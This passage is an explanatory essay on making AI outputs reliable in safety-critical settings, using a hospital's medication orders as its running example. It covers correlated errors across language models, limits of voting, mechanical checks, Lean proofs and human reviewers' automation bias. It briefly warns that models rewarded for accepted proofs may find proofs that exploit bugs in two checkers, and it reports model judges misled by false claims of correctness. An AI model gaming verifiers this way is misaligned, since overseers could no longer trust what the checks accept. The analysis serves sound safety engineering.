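Those systems relied on N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and fail independently, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion.

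Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested thoroughly.

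Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults came from geometry that is easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so a shared teacher does not fully explain them.

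Knight and Leveson tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. The study used 23 models in five coding agents from different developers, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

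Changing the developer or the programming language did not prevent shared failures. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different coding agents, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

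Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests.

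### Different language models, same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so models from different companies may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

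Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Voting may therefore remove a smaller share of the errors that more accurate models make, although these models make fewer errors overall.

Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

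Newer models still tend to give the same answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Oak is a valid answer, so this result shows shared habits rather than shared errors, but it suggests that votes can easily look independent when they are not.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models with less than 60% accuracy. But choosing only strong models doesn't necessarily help much. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used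 small models to judge whether answers were correct, the best panel of three scored 89.61% and the best single model 89.55%.

### How much error a vote leaves behind

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the overlap in more detail. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. They treated each model's judgement of a case as a score with one part common to all the models and one part specific to that model. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the common part. It is 0 if the models are independent and 1 if they always err on the same cases.

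Repeated runs of a single model had a median correlation of 1.00, and voting across three runs was barely better than using one. The average correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6.

Adding voters averages out the individual parts of the scores but leaves the common part untouched. If each model is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below

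Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. With ρ at 0.6 and models that are 80% accurate, even an unlimited number of voters would only reduce the error rate from 20% to about 14%. For the hospital's model, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the floor is about 1 in 30,000. That would be a large improvement, but it is still about 120 times the hospital's limit. The figure is only a rough guide, because it applies a correlation measured on tasks where models err often to errors that are much rarer.

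Repetition worked very well in the million-move experiment, yet repeated runs were almost perfectly correlated in Li and Hai's tests, probably because the two tasks produced different kinds of error. In the puzzle, the model could do each step correctly but occasionally slipped. Li and Hai's tests required judgement, and when the model misjudged a case once, it tended to misjudge it again. Copying a dose from a clear note resembles the puzzle, while interpreting an ambiguous note resembles the judgement tests.

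### Making errors less alike

Using models from different families is the easiest way to reduce shared errors, and a correlation of 0.6 is better than one near 1. But models with correlated errors still count as fewer independent votes than the number of models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates the effective number of independent votes with a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is here the ordinary correlation between their errors. Ten models with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 votes. The paper proposes giving each family one vote, so that a large family can't outvote the others.

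Models from different companies may still make the same errors. After adjusting for model capability, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases than other models did. The hospital would do better to test candidate models on its own notes and combine those that fail on different orders.

Such a test can reveal shared errors, but it can't prove that they are rare enough. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are over 300 times as frequent, yet a century of testing would probably not show one. For the same reason, the hospital can't multiply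 the error rates of three models. To show directly that the vote meets its limit, the hospital would still need the 11 million clean orders that the rule of three requires.

Varying the prompt may also help. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording it between samples, so that one awkward phrase or layout doesn't mislead the model every time. They did not test this in the million-move run. On move 10,241, listing the disks from top to bottom in some prompts might have exposed the misreading.

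Using different sources of information can help with errors that no rewording can fix, such as a penicillin allergy missing from the note. Ten models that read only the note may all miss the allergy, but a system that reads the patient's record might catch it. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording which sources each AI worker used, because a shared source can explain why several workers made the same mistake.

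The remaining option is to combine different methods. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) combined a language model with smaller models of another design to judge how well products matched shoppers' searches. The language model and one of the smaller models disagreed on 14.2% of the test cases, and on 26.8% of those in the most abstract task. Voting needs methods that behave differently, as these do, but their disagreement doesn't show that their errors are independent.

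The case for using different information and methods therefore rests more on engineering logic than on measured results. Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware, where designers work out which failures the components could share and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. For the hospital, that means listing the ways every model could misread the same note, then adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on reading the note.

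## Which outputs can a mechanical check guarantee?

A mechanical check is a program that works independently of the model and accepts or rejects each output by fixed rules. For example, a program can compare every dose with a table of maximum doses. It doesn't use the clinician's note, so an odd abbreviation there can't affect the comparison. If the program and the table are correct, no order above the maximum gets through, however many the model writes. But a wrong dose below the maximum still passes, because the check catches only the errors its rules cover.

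### Why the model's error rate stops mattering

A check is sound for a property if it never accepts an output that lacks that property. Suppose the hospital's check is sound for the property "the dose is at most the listed maximum", and the model writes 1,000 orders a day, one of which exceeds the maximum. The check returns that order to the clinicians. If a new version of the model exceeds the maximum a hundred times as often, the check returns 100 orders a day. The clinicians have more work, but no order above the maximum reaches a patient in either case.

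For this one kind of error, the hospital needs evidence about a short program instead of 11 million test orders for a language model. Engineers can test such a program exhaustively or prove it correct.

Samani and Atkeson distinguish systems with an independently verified mechanism of this kind from those without one. The mechanism may check an output before anyone uses it, or limit what an agent can do while it runs. Either way, it can prevent an error completely, because it acts on whatever the model produces. Without one, a system can only keep the risk within a bound, as KnowNo does when its robot asks which bowl to put in the microwave. No program can check which bowl the speaker meant. A simulator or a second language model can help in such cases, but both make mistakes.

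### Toy blocks and two kinds of checker

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) compared the two kinds of system directly in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, the study mentioned earlier in which GPT-4 accepted most of its own invalid toy-block plans. GPT-4 produced 40 valid plans when given a single try at each of 100 problems.

They then let a checker send each plan back with comments, for up to 15 rounds. In one set-up the checker was GPT-4 itself, and in the other it was VAL, a conventional program that tests whether a plan follows the rules and reaches the goal.

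| Checker | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Problems with no accepted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 38 | 8 |
| VAL | 88 | 0 | 12 |

All 12 of VAL's failures are abstentions, so a person can take over those cases, but a robot would have carried out GPT-4's 38 wrong plans because nothing flagged the errors.

VAL's verdicts on whether plans were valid helped GPT-4 more than its comments on their errors. On a set of 50 problems, GPT-4 solved 37 with the verdicts alone, 43 when the feedback also described the first error, and 43 when it listed every error.

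Retrying is safe with a sound check because the check rejects every wrong plan, no matter how many attempts are made. With a fallible judge, the risk of accepting a wrong output grows with each wrong attempt. If a judge passes 10% of wrong outputs and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 15 wrong attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

### How well recent models judge

Models have become better critics since 2023. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-criticism raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, from 20.3% to 29.7% on planning problems stated in ordinary language.

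*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) tested eight newer models as judges of 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions, 107 of which contained an error. Claude Fable 5, the best judge overall, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished between the two.

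Fable 5 did far better than GPT-4 had with the toy blocks, though the tasks are too different to compare exactly. It still passed more than a quarter of the flawed solutions. Some of these misses may be matters of opinion, because the physicists and the AI models that labelled the solutions agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

Judges were also easy to mislead. Fable 5 flagged 83% of solutions with wrong answers, but only 19% when Yeadon and colleagues told it that those answers were known to be correct. A judge with an outdated dosing guide might therefore overlook errors that it would have caught without the guide.

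### What each kind of check guarantees

Mechanical checks differ in how much of an output's correctness they cover.

| Check | What it guarantees | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar constraint | The output has the required form | "50 mg" instead of "5 mg" |
| Database lookup | The named item exists | The wrong drug, correctly spelled |
| Range and interaction rules | Values are within limits and no listed conflict occurs | A wrong dose within the limits |
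| Type checker | A program never mixes up declared kinds of data | A wrong formula with the right units |
| Tests | A program works on the tested inputs | A failure on an untested input |
| Formal proof | The proved property holds for every input the theorem covers | Anything the theorem leaves out |

Before the model picks each token, a grammar constraint sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero. If the dose has to be a number followed by "mg", the model can't write "a small amount". The constraint can hide a problem, because a model that would otherwise have asked about the dose has to enter a number. The format should therefore include an option such as "dose unclear".

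A lookup can confirm that the hospital stocks a drug or that a court case cited in a legal brief exists. It can catch an invented case, but not a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument.

Range rules catch the most extreme errors but miss wrong values within the permitted range. If a drug's limit is 15 mg per kilogram, the largest permitted dose for a 20 kg child is 300 mg. The rule rejects an order for 3,000 mg. But if the clinician wrote 150 mg and the model wrote 250 mg, the rule accepts the order.

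The check also depends on the recorded weight being correct. If someone entered the child's weight in pounds, as 44, the check would allow 660 mg. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a proved check on agents' actions, therefore limits its guarantees to the written specification and trusted inputs.

The hospital could add a stricter rule that accepts a dose only if the same number and unit appear in the note. This would catch the 250 mg error unless the note mentioned 250 mg for some other reason. It would also return every note that leaves the dose to be calculated, so coverage would fall.

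Type checkers and tests apply when the model's output is a program. A type checker examines the program without running it. If engineers declare milligrams and milligrams per kilogram as different types, it rejects any program that adds one to the other. In the website described in *A complete production webapp in Lean*, types also ensure that links match the pages they lead to. Tests are less conclusive. By the rule of three, if a program passes n independent, randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

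### A proof too long to read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Claude's mistakes along the way don't matter, because a sound kernel rejects any proof that contains a wrong step.

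A valid proof of the wrong statement would have been useless, but people had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

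The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), release notes from the non-profit that develops Lean, describes a flaw that a researcher found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the flaw to make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Six days later, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another flaw with the same effect.

Several groups have written independent checkers for Lean proofs, but in July 2026 a second checker did not catch every invalid proof. The checker nanoda did not share the second kernel flaw, but it had a bug of its own, and the researcher Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

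Knight and Leveson's experiment was about programs that fail together by accident. A search for a proof that two checkers will both accept can also find one that exploits an unrelated bug in each. Developers who reward a model for every accepted proof should expect it to find such proofs.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also ran the checks on an inert copy, so hidden code in the original files could not interfere.

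This is the strongest example of a mechanical check because the specification is short, precise and public, and covers everything that matters about the result. A medication order has no such specification. Whether it is right depends on what the clinician meant and on the patient's condition, so it cannot be mathematically proved correct.

### Writing the program once

Developers can use a model to write a program, then verify the program and run it without the model, instead of checking each output. The hospital could do this for dose calculations. The program would always return the same dose for the same drug, weight and measure of kidney function, and engineers could prove that the dose never exceeds the limit.

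A language model would still have to find the drug and the weight in the note, unless clinicians entered them in a form. But a new version of the model would no longer affect the calculation, so evidence that the calculation is reliable would not have to be gathered again from scratch.

Models can already write programs with such proofs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original.

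The blogger removed the proofs and documentation, then had a Claude agent attack the program with 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the part that opens archives, where a 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes could cause a crash. The other was in software that every Lean program relies on.

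The theorem also leaves out something obvious. Taken alone, it would hold for a program that copies its input and compresses nothing.

Companies are using this approach for important software. Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" (Lean FRO, 2026).

Sometimes the proof covers a model of the software instead of the software itself. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, proves security properties for a Lean version of Cedar, its language for access rules. Lean FRO explains that AWS then runs this version and the production code on the same inputs and compares the results, so the match between the two is tested rather than proved. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar gap in its own method, which translates a program into another language before proving anything about it.

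A verified program also repeats any mistake in its specification. If the pharmacists approve the wrong formula for patients with weak kidneys, the program will give every such patient the wrong dose, and the proof will still be valid.

### Rules that miss the point

A specification can match the wording of a rule and still miss its purpose. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives an example from AWS, a rule that requires logging to be switched on for all methods of a web service (the kinds of request it handles). Acar and Goldweber had a language model translate the rule into logic ten times.

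A vote among the ten translations would have chosen an unsafe version. Four of them required only that every configured method have logging, so a service with no configured methods would pass. Three others also required at least one configured method, as AWS intended, and the remaining three gave other readings.

A hospital could easily make the same mistake. The rule "the drug must not conflict with any recorded allergy" accepts every drug for a patient whose allergies nobody has recorded. A safer rule would also require that someone has confirmed the allergy list.

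Acar and Goldweber propose a way to reduce this danger. A logic solver, a program that can prove that one formula implies another, sorts the translations by strictness. The system starts with the strictest translation. Before it moves to a looser one, a language model judges whether the extra cases that the looser one allows still comply with the original rule. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts those cases, because wrongly rejecting them just makes the final rule stricter than necessary.

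They tried this on 64 security rules. For 44 of them, all the translations were logically equivalent, though agreement does not prove them right. For the other 20, choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe rule in 5 cases, while their method gave none. When the same model judged each translation as a whole, it chose an unsafe rule in 5 cases and rejected every translation in 6 others. Small comparisons are evidently easier for a model than a single overall judgement.

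With only 20 cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 15% by the rule of three. In a larger trial with 152 rules, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged, so there may have been more. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote and judged the translations, so a single misreading could have affected all three steps.

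### How accurate are translations into logic?

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. Three language models then translate each answer's claims into the same logic. If the translations agree, a solver determines whether the claims follow from the rules.

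In one example, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The fee is $35.75 if paid entirely in cash, but the policy also lets visitors pay part of it with discounted credits, which reduces the total to $35.34. The solver found this option, while Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, accepted the chatbot's answer.

An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 question-answer pairs, using rules that nobody had corrected. This gave 1,131 decisions on right answers and 558 on wrong ones.

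| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

The researchers report a "soundness" of 99.4% because only 10 of the service's 1,689 decisions were approvals of wrong answers. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, which is different from soundness in the logical sense. The service approved about 1 in 56 of the wrong answers and only 15% of the right ones. The hospital's safety case allows its safeguards together to let through 1 dangerous order in 3,650.

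Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also nearly half of the right ones. A sound solver can guarantee little when it receives the wrong formulas, as the remaining 10 show. The researchers made many of the test's wrong answers by mechanically altering right ones, so the rate could differ for a chatbot's own mistakes.

Amazon's service had its main advantage over language-model judges when a chatbot could revise its answers. The test included 14 questions whose answers were not in the source documents. After up to ten revisions, a single language-model judge had approved answers to all 14, a panel of three had approved answers to 9, and Amazon's service had approved an answer to 1. Repeated attempts make a weak judge more likely to approve a bad answer, as the 79% calculation suggests.

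Experts also spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy by hand, which reduced the wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised the right ones from 11 to 20 out of 44. The test contained only 18 answers that the service should have rejected, and the experts had used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

Much of the work was settling what the policy meant. The policy allowed a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but did not make clear whether this applied to passengers who travelled anyway. It also stated a general rule against refunds and listed the exceptions elsewhere, so the translated rules contradicted each other.

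An and colleagues list tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions among the things that are hard to translate without expert help, and hospital dosing guides contain many of all three.

The formal language a model writes in also affects its accuracy. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 when it wrote rules for CPMpy, a Python library, and 0.69 when it used DIMACS, a bare format of numbered variables. F1 combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of actual positives found. A hospital should therefore let the model write in a readable language and use ordinary software to convert the result.

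### Checking the specification

No solver can prove that a formula matches an English sentence, because the sentence has no exact meaning to compare the formula with. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) makes this point and tests a translation on concrete examples instead. For example, a formula for the rule that no machine may have two repairers should reject a case in which two technicians repair the same machine. Pharmacists could write similar examples for the hospital's dose rules.

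Translating a requirement repeatedly can show where its wording needs attention. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this method to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. It generates the translations at temperature 1 to bring out different readings. Disagreement between translations gives an engineer a specific question to answer, but the method misses any misreading that all the translations share.

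The people who know what a rule should mean often can't read formal logic. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool calculates exactly which requests a policy allows, then has a language model simplify the description. It rejects any simplification that departs too far from the calculated version. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

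For the hospital, such a description might read, "Allows up to 300 mg for a child of 20 kg, and any dose if the record gives no weight." A pharmacist with no training in logic could spot the problem in the second half.

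## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

A pharmacist who reads every order can notice a mistake that no rule covers, but how often reviewers catch errors varies widely. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools for clinical notes, describes one set of notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that only 1 of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference identified a flaw that experimenters had inserted in a paper. The hospital's combined safeguards must let through no more than 1 dangerous order in 3,650, so the hospital needs to know which of these results its pharmacists' performance would be closer to.

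### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It leads them to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag. People made both errors before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In another study, wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

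*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes in detail the best-known experiment on medical images, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the experimenters had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

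| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop comes from losing good advice and part from following bad advice. Even so, very experienced readers got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, so improvements in AI since 2023 don't make it obsolete. But a real product that was wrong on 30% of images might soon lose its users' trust.

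Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

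Language models have a similar effect. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

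In the trial, physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, assuming that scores on the other three didn't change. Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, the trial still shows what can happen when advice is wrong, even though GPT-4o is now obsolete and newer models give wrong advice less often.

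### Fluent text and little time

Clumsy wording used to be a sign that a text needed checking, but generated text reads equally well whether it is right or wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. Two of the three recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. The sentence would look normal in any other note, so only someone who remembers that the consultation was by telephone can see that it must be false.

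Reading a finished note also takes a different kind of effort from writing one. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that writing forces clinicians to decide what matters, while a fluent draft encourages them to accept it quickly. They add that the published studies of AI scribes measure time saved and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors in the notes they sign.

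In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found over 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations, some of them submitted by people without a lawyer. The number is growing every year. The catch rate can't be calculated from this count, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing. But looking up a case is among the easiest checks in legal work, and many people evidently didn't do it.

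A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender described asking an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable, and the lawyer discovered only by reading the cited case that it didn't say what the tool claimed.

Programmers also tend to trust generated work too much. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-assisted code review with expert developers. AI-written reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code, but the developers saved no time and found only more minor problems, with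 no additional serious ones.

Time pressure makes all of this worse. If one pharmacist had to review the hospital's 1,000 daily orders in an eight-hour shift without breaks, she would have about 29 seconds for each. That may be enough to read the order, but hardly enough to compare it with the note and the patient's record. Mondaq points out in a legal commentary that firms often buy AI for its speed, and careful review uses up the time they hoped to save.

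### Why people miss rare errors

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that first demonstrated the effect in visual search, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

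Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes, that people become worse at telling targets from other things and that they demand more evidence before reporting a target. People's ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed, but the amount of evidence they demanded rose sharply, by 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies with striking results may have inflated this figure.

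Suppose a viewer feels some degree of suspicion about every image and reports a target when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that her threshold went up by about 0.95. The higher threshold would also reduce her false alarms, for example from 10% of the harmless images to about 1.3%.

This is a sensible response if the viewer only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Let q be the share of orders that are dangerous. To minimise the total harm from both kinds of mistake, a reviewer should stop an order when

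(chance of this evidence if the order is dangerous) / (chance of this evidence if it is safe) > (1 − q)/q × (harm of a false alarm)/(harm of a miss)

If 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous and both mistakes are equally harmful, a pharmacist should query an order only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely for a dangerous order as for a safe one. If missing a dangerous order is 9,999 times as harmful as querying a safe one, that threshold falls to about 0.1, so she should query an order even when the evidence is about 10 times as likely for a safe one. The low-prevalence effect moves reviewers towards the higher threshold, which suits a task where both mistakes are equally harmful.

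Expertise doesn't reliably help. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of images and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, regular breaks could help, in addition to instructions to be more suspicious.

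Nearly all of this evidence comes from people searching images, and most of the experiments on rare targets used rates between 2% and 5%. It is therefore uncertain how large the effect is for someone reading text with one dangerous error in 1,000. The effect is unlikely to disappear, since Caruso and colleagues found that it grows as the gap in frequency widens.

### When a better model has worse reviewers

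A better model makes fewer errors, so its reviewers see fewer of them and have more reason to trust it. As a result, they will probably miss a larger share. The table uses invented miss rates to show what this might mean for the hospital's 365,000 orders a year.

| Model's rate of dangerous errors | Errors the model makes in a year | Share the pharmacists miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
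| 1 in 100 | 3,650 | 30% | 1,095 |
| 1 in 150 | 2,433 | 50% | 1,217 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 365 | 50% | 183 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37 | 70% | 26 |

In the second row, the better model leads to more harm than the first because the pharmacists' miss rate rises by a larger factor than the model's error rate falls. This effect is limited because pharmacists can't miss more than 100% of the errors. If they miss 30% now, their miss rate can grow at most 3.3-fold, so a model that makes less than 30% as many errors as the first will be safer overall even if the pharmacists stop paying attention and catch nothing.

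The larger danger is that a safety case will underestimate how many errors reviewers miss. A hospital that measured a 70% catch rate with its old model can't assume that reviewers will miss only 30% of the new model's errors. For the last row, that assumption would predict 11 missed errors a year instead of 26. The hospital has to measure the catch rate again whenever the model changes, and at a realistic frequency of errors.

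### Errors of omission

If a clinician's note asks for two drugs and the model writes an order for only one, every field in that order may be correct. A pharmacist can then find the mistake only by comparing the order with the note.

Omissions are common in generated clinical text. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. In three audits of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged possible omissions in 25 generated summaries of hospital stays, and in 24 of the summaries both confirmed at least one omission that mattered.

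The clinicians often disagreed about what matters, though. Of the 141 omissions that at least one of them confirmed, both confirmed only 71. A hospital that wants reviewers to catch omissions therefore has to define what a complete document contains.

Giving reviewers the source helps only partly. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare generated summaries with the original records or conversations and flag any important omissions. Working alone, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review. GPT-5 produced the list of omissions used to calculate that percentage, and its judgements agreed with clinicians' somewhat less well than clinicians agreed with each other.

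In about half of the 75 reviews, software also marked the source sentences that it considered important and probably missing. The marks and the clinicians' own highlights together covered 79.0% of the omissions, with no increase in time. The clinicians themselves highlighted only 60.3%, which was more than without the marks, but the difference could be due to chance. Only the software marked the other 18.7%, and the study doesn't establish how many of those the clinicians accepted. For long hospital records, the software had to mark 62% of all source sentences to reach its safety target, so the marks don't narrow the search much.

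Language models are poor at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and tested how often a model judge scored the flawed note lower. Eight versions of the judge did so for 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of those with a missing fact, where guessing would achieve 50%.

The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the best version detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The same method would suit human reviewers, because they would answer a definite question about each fact instead of a vague one about whether anything is missing.

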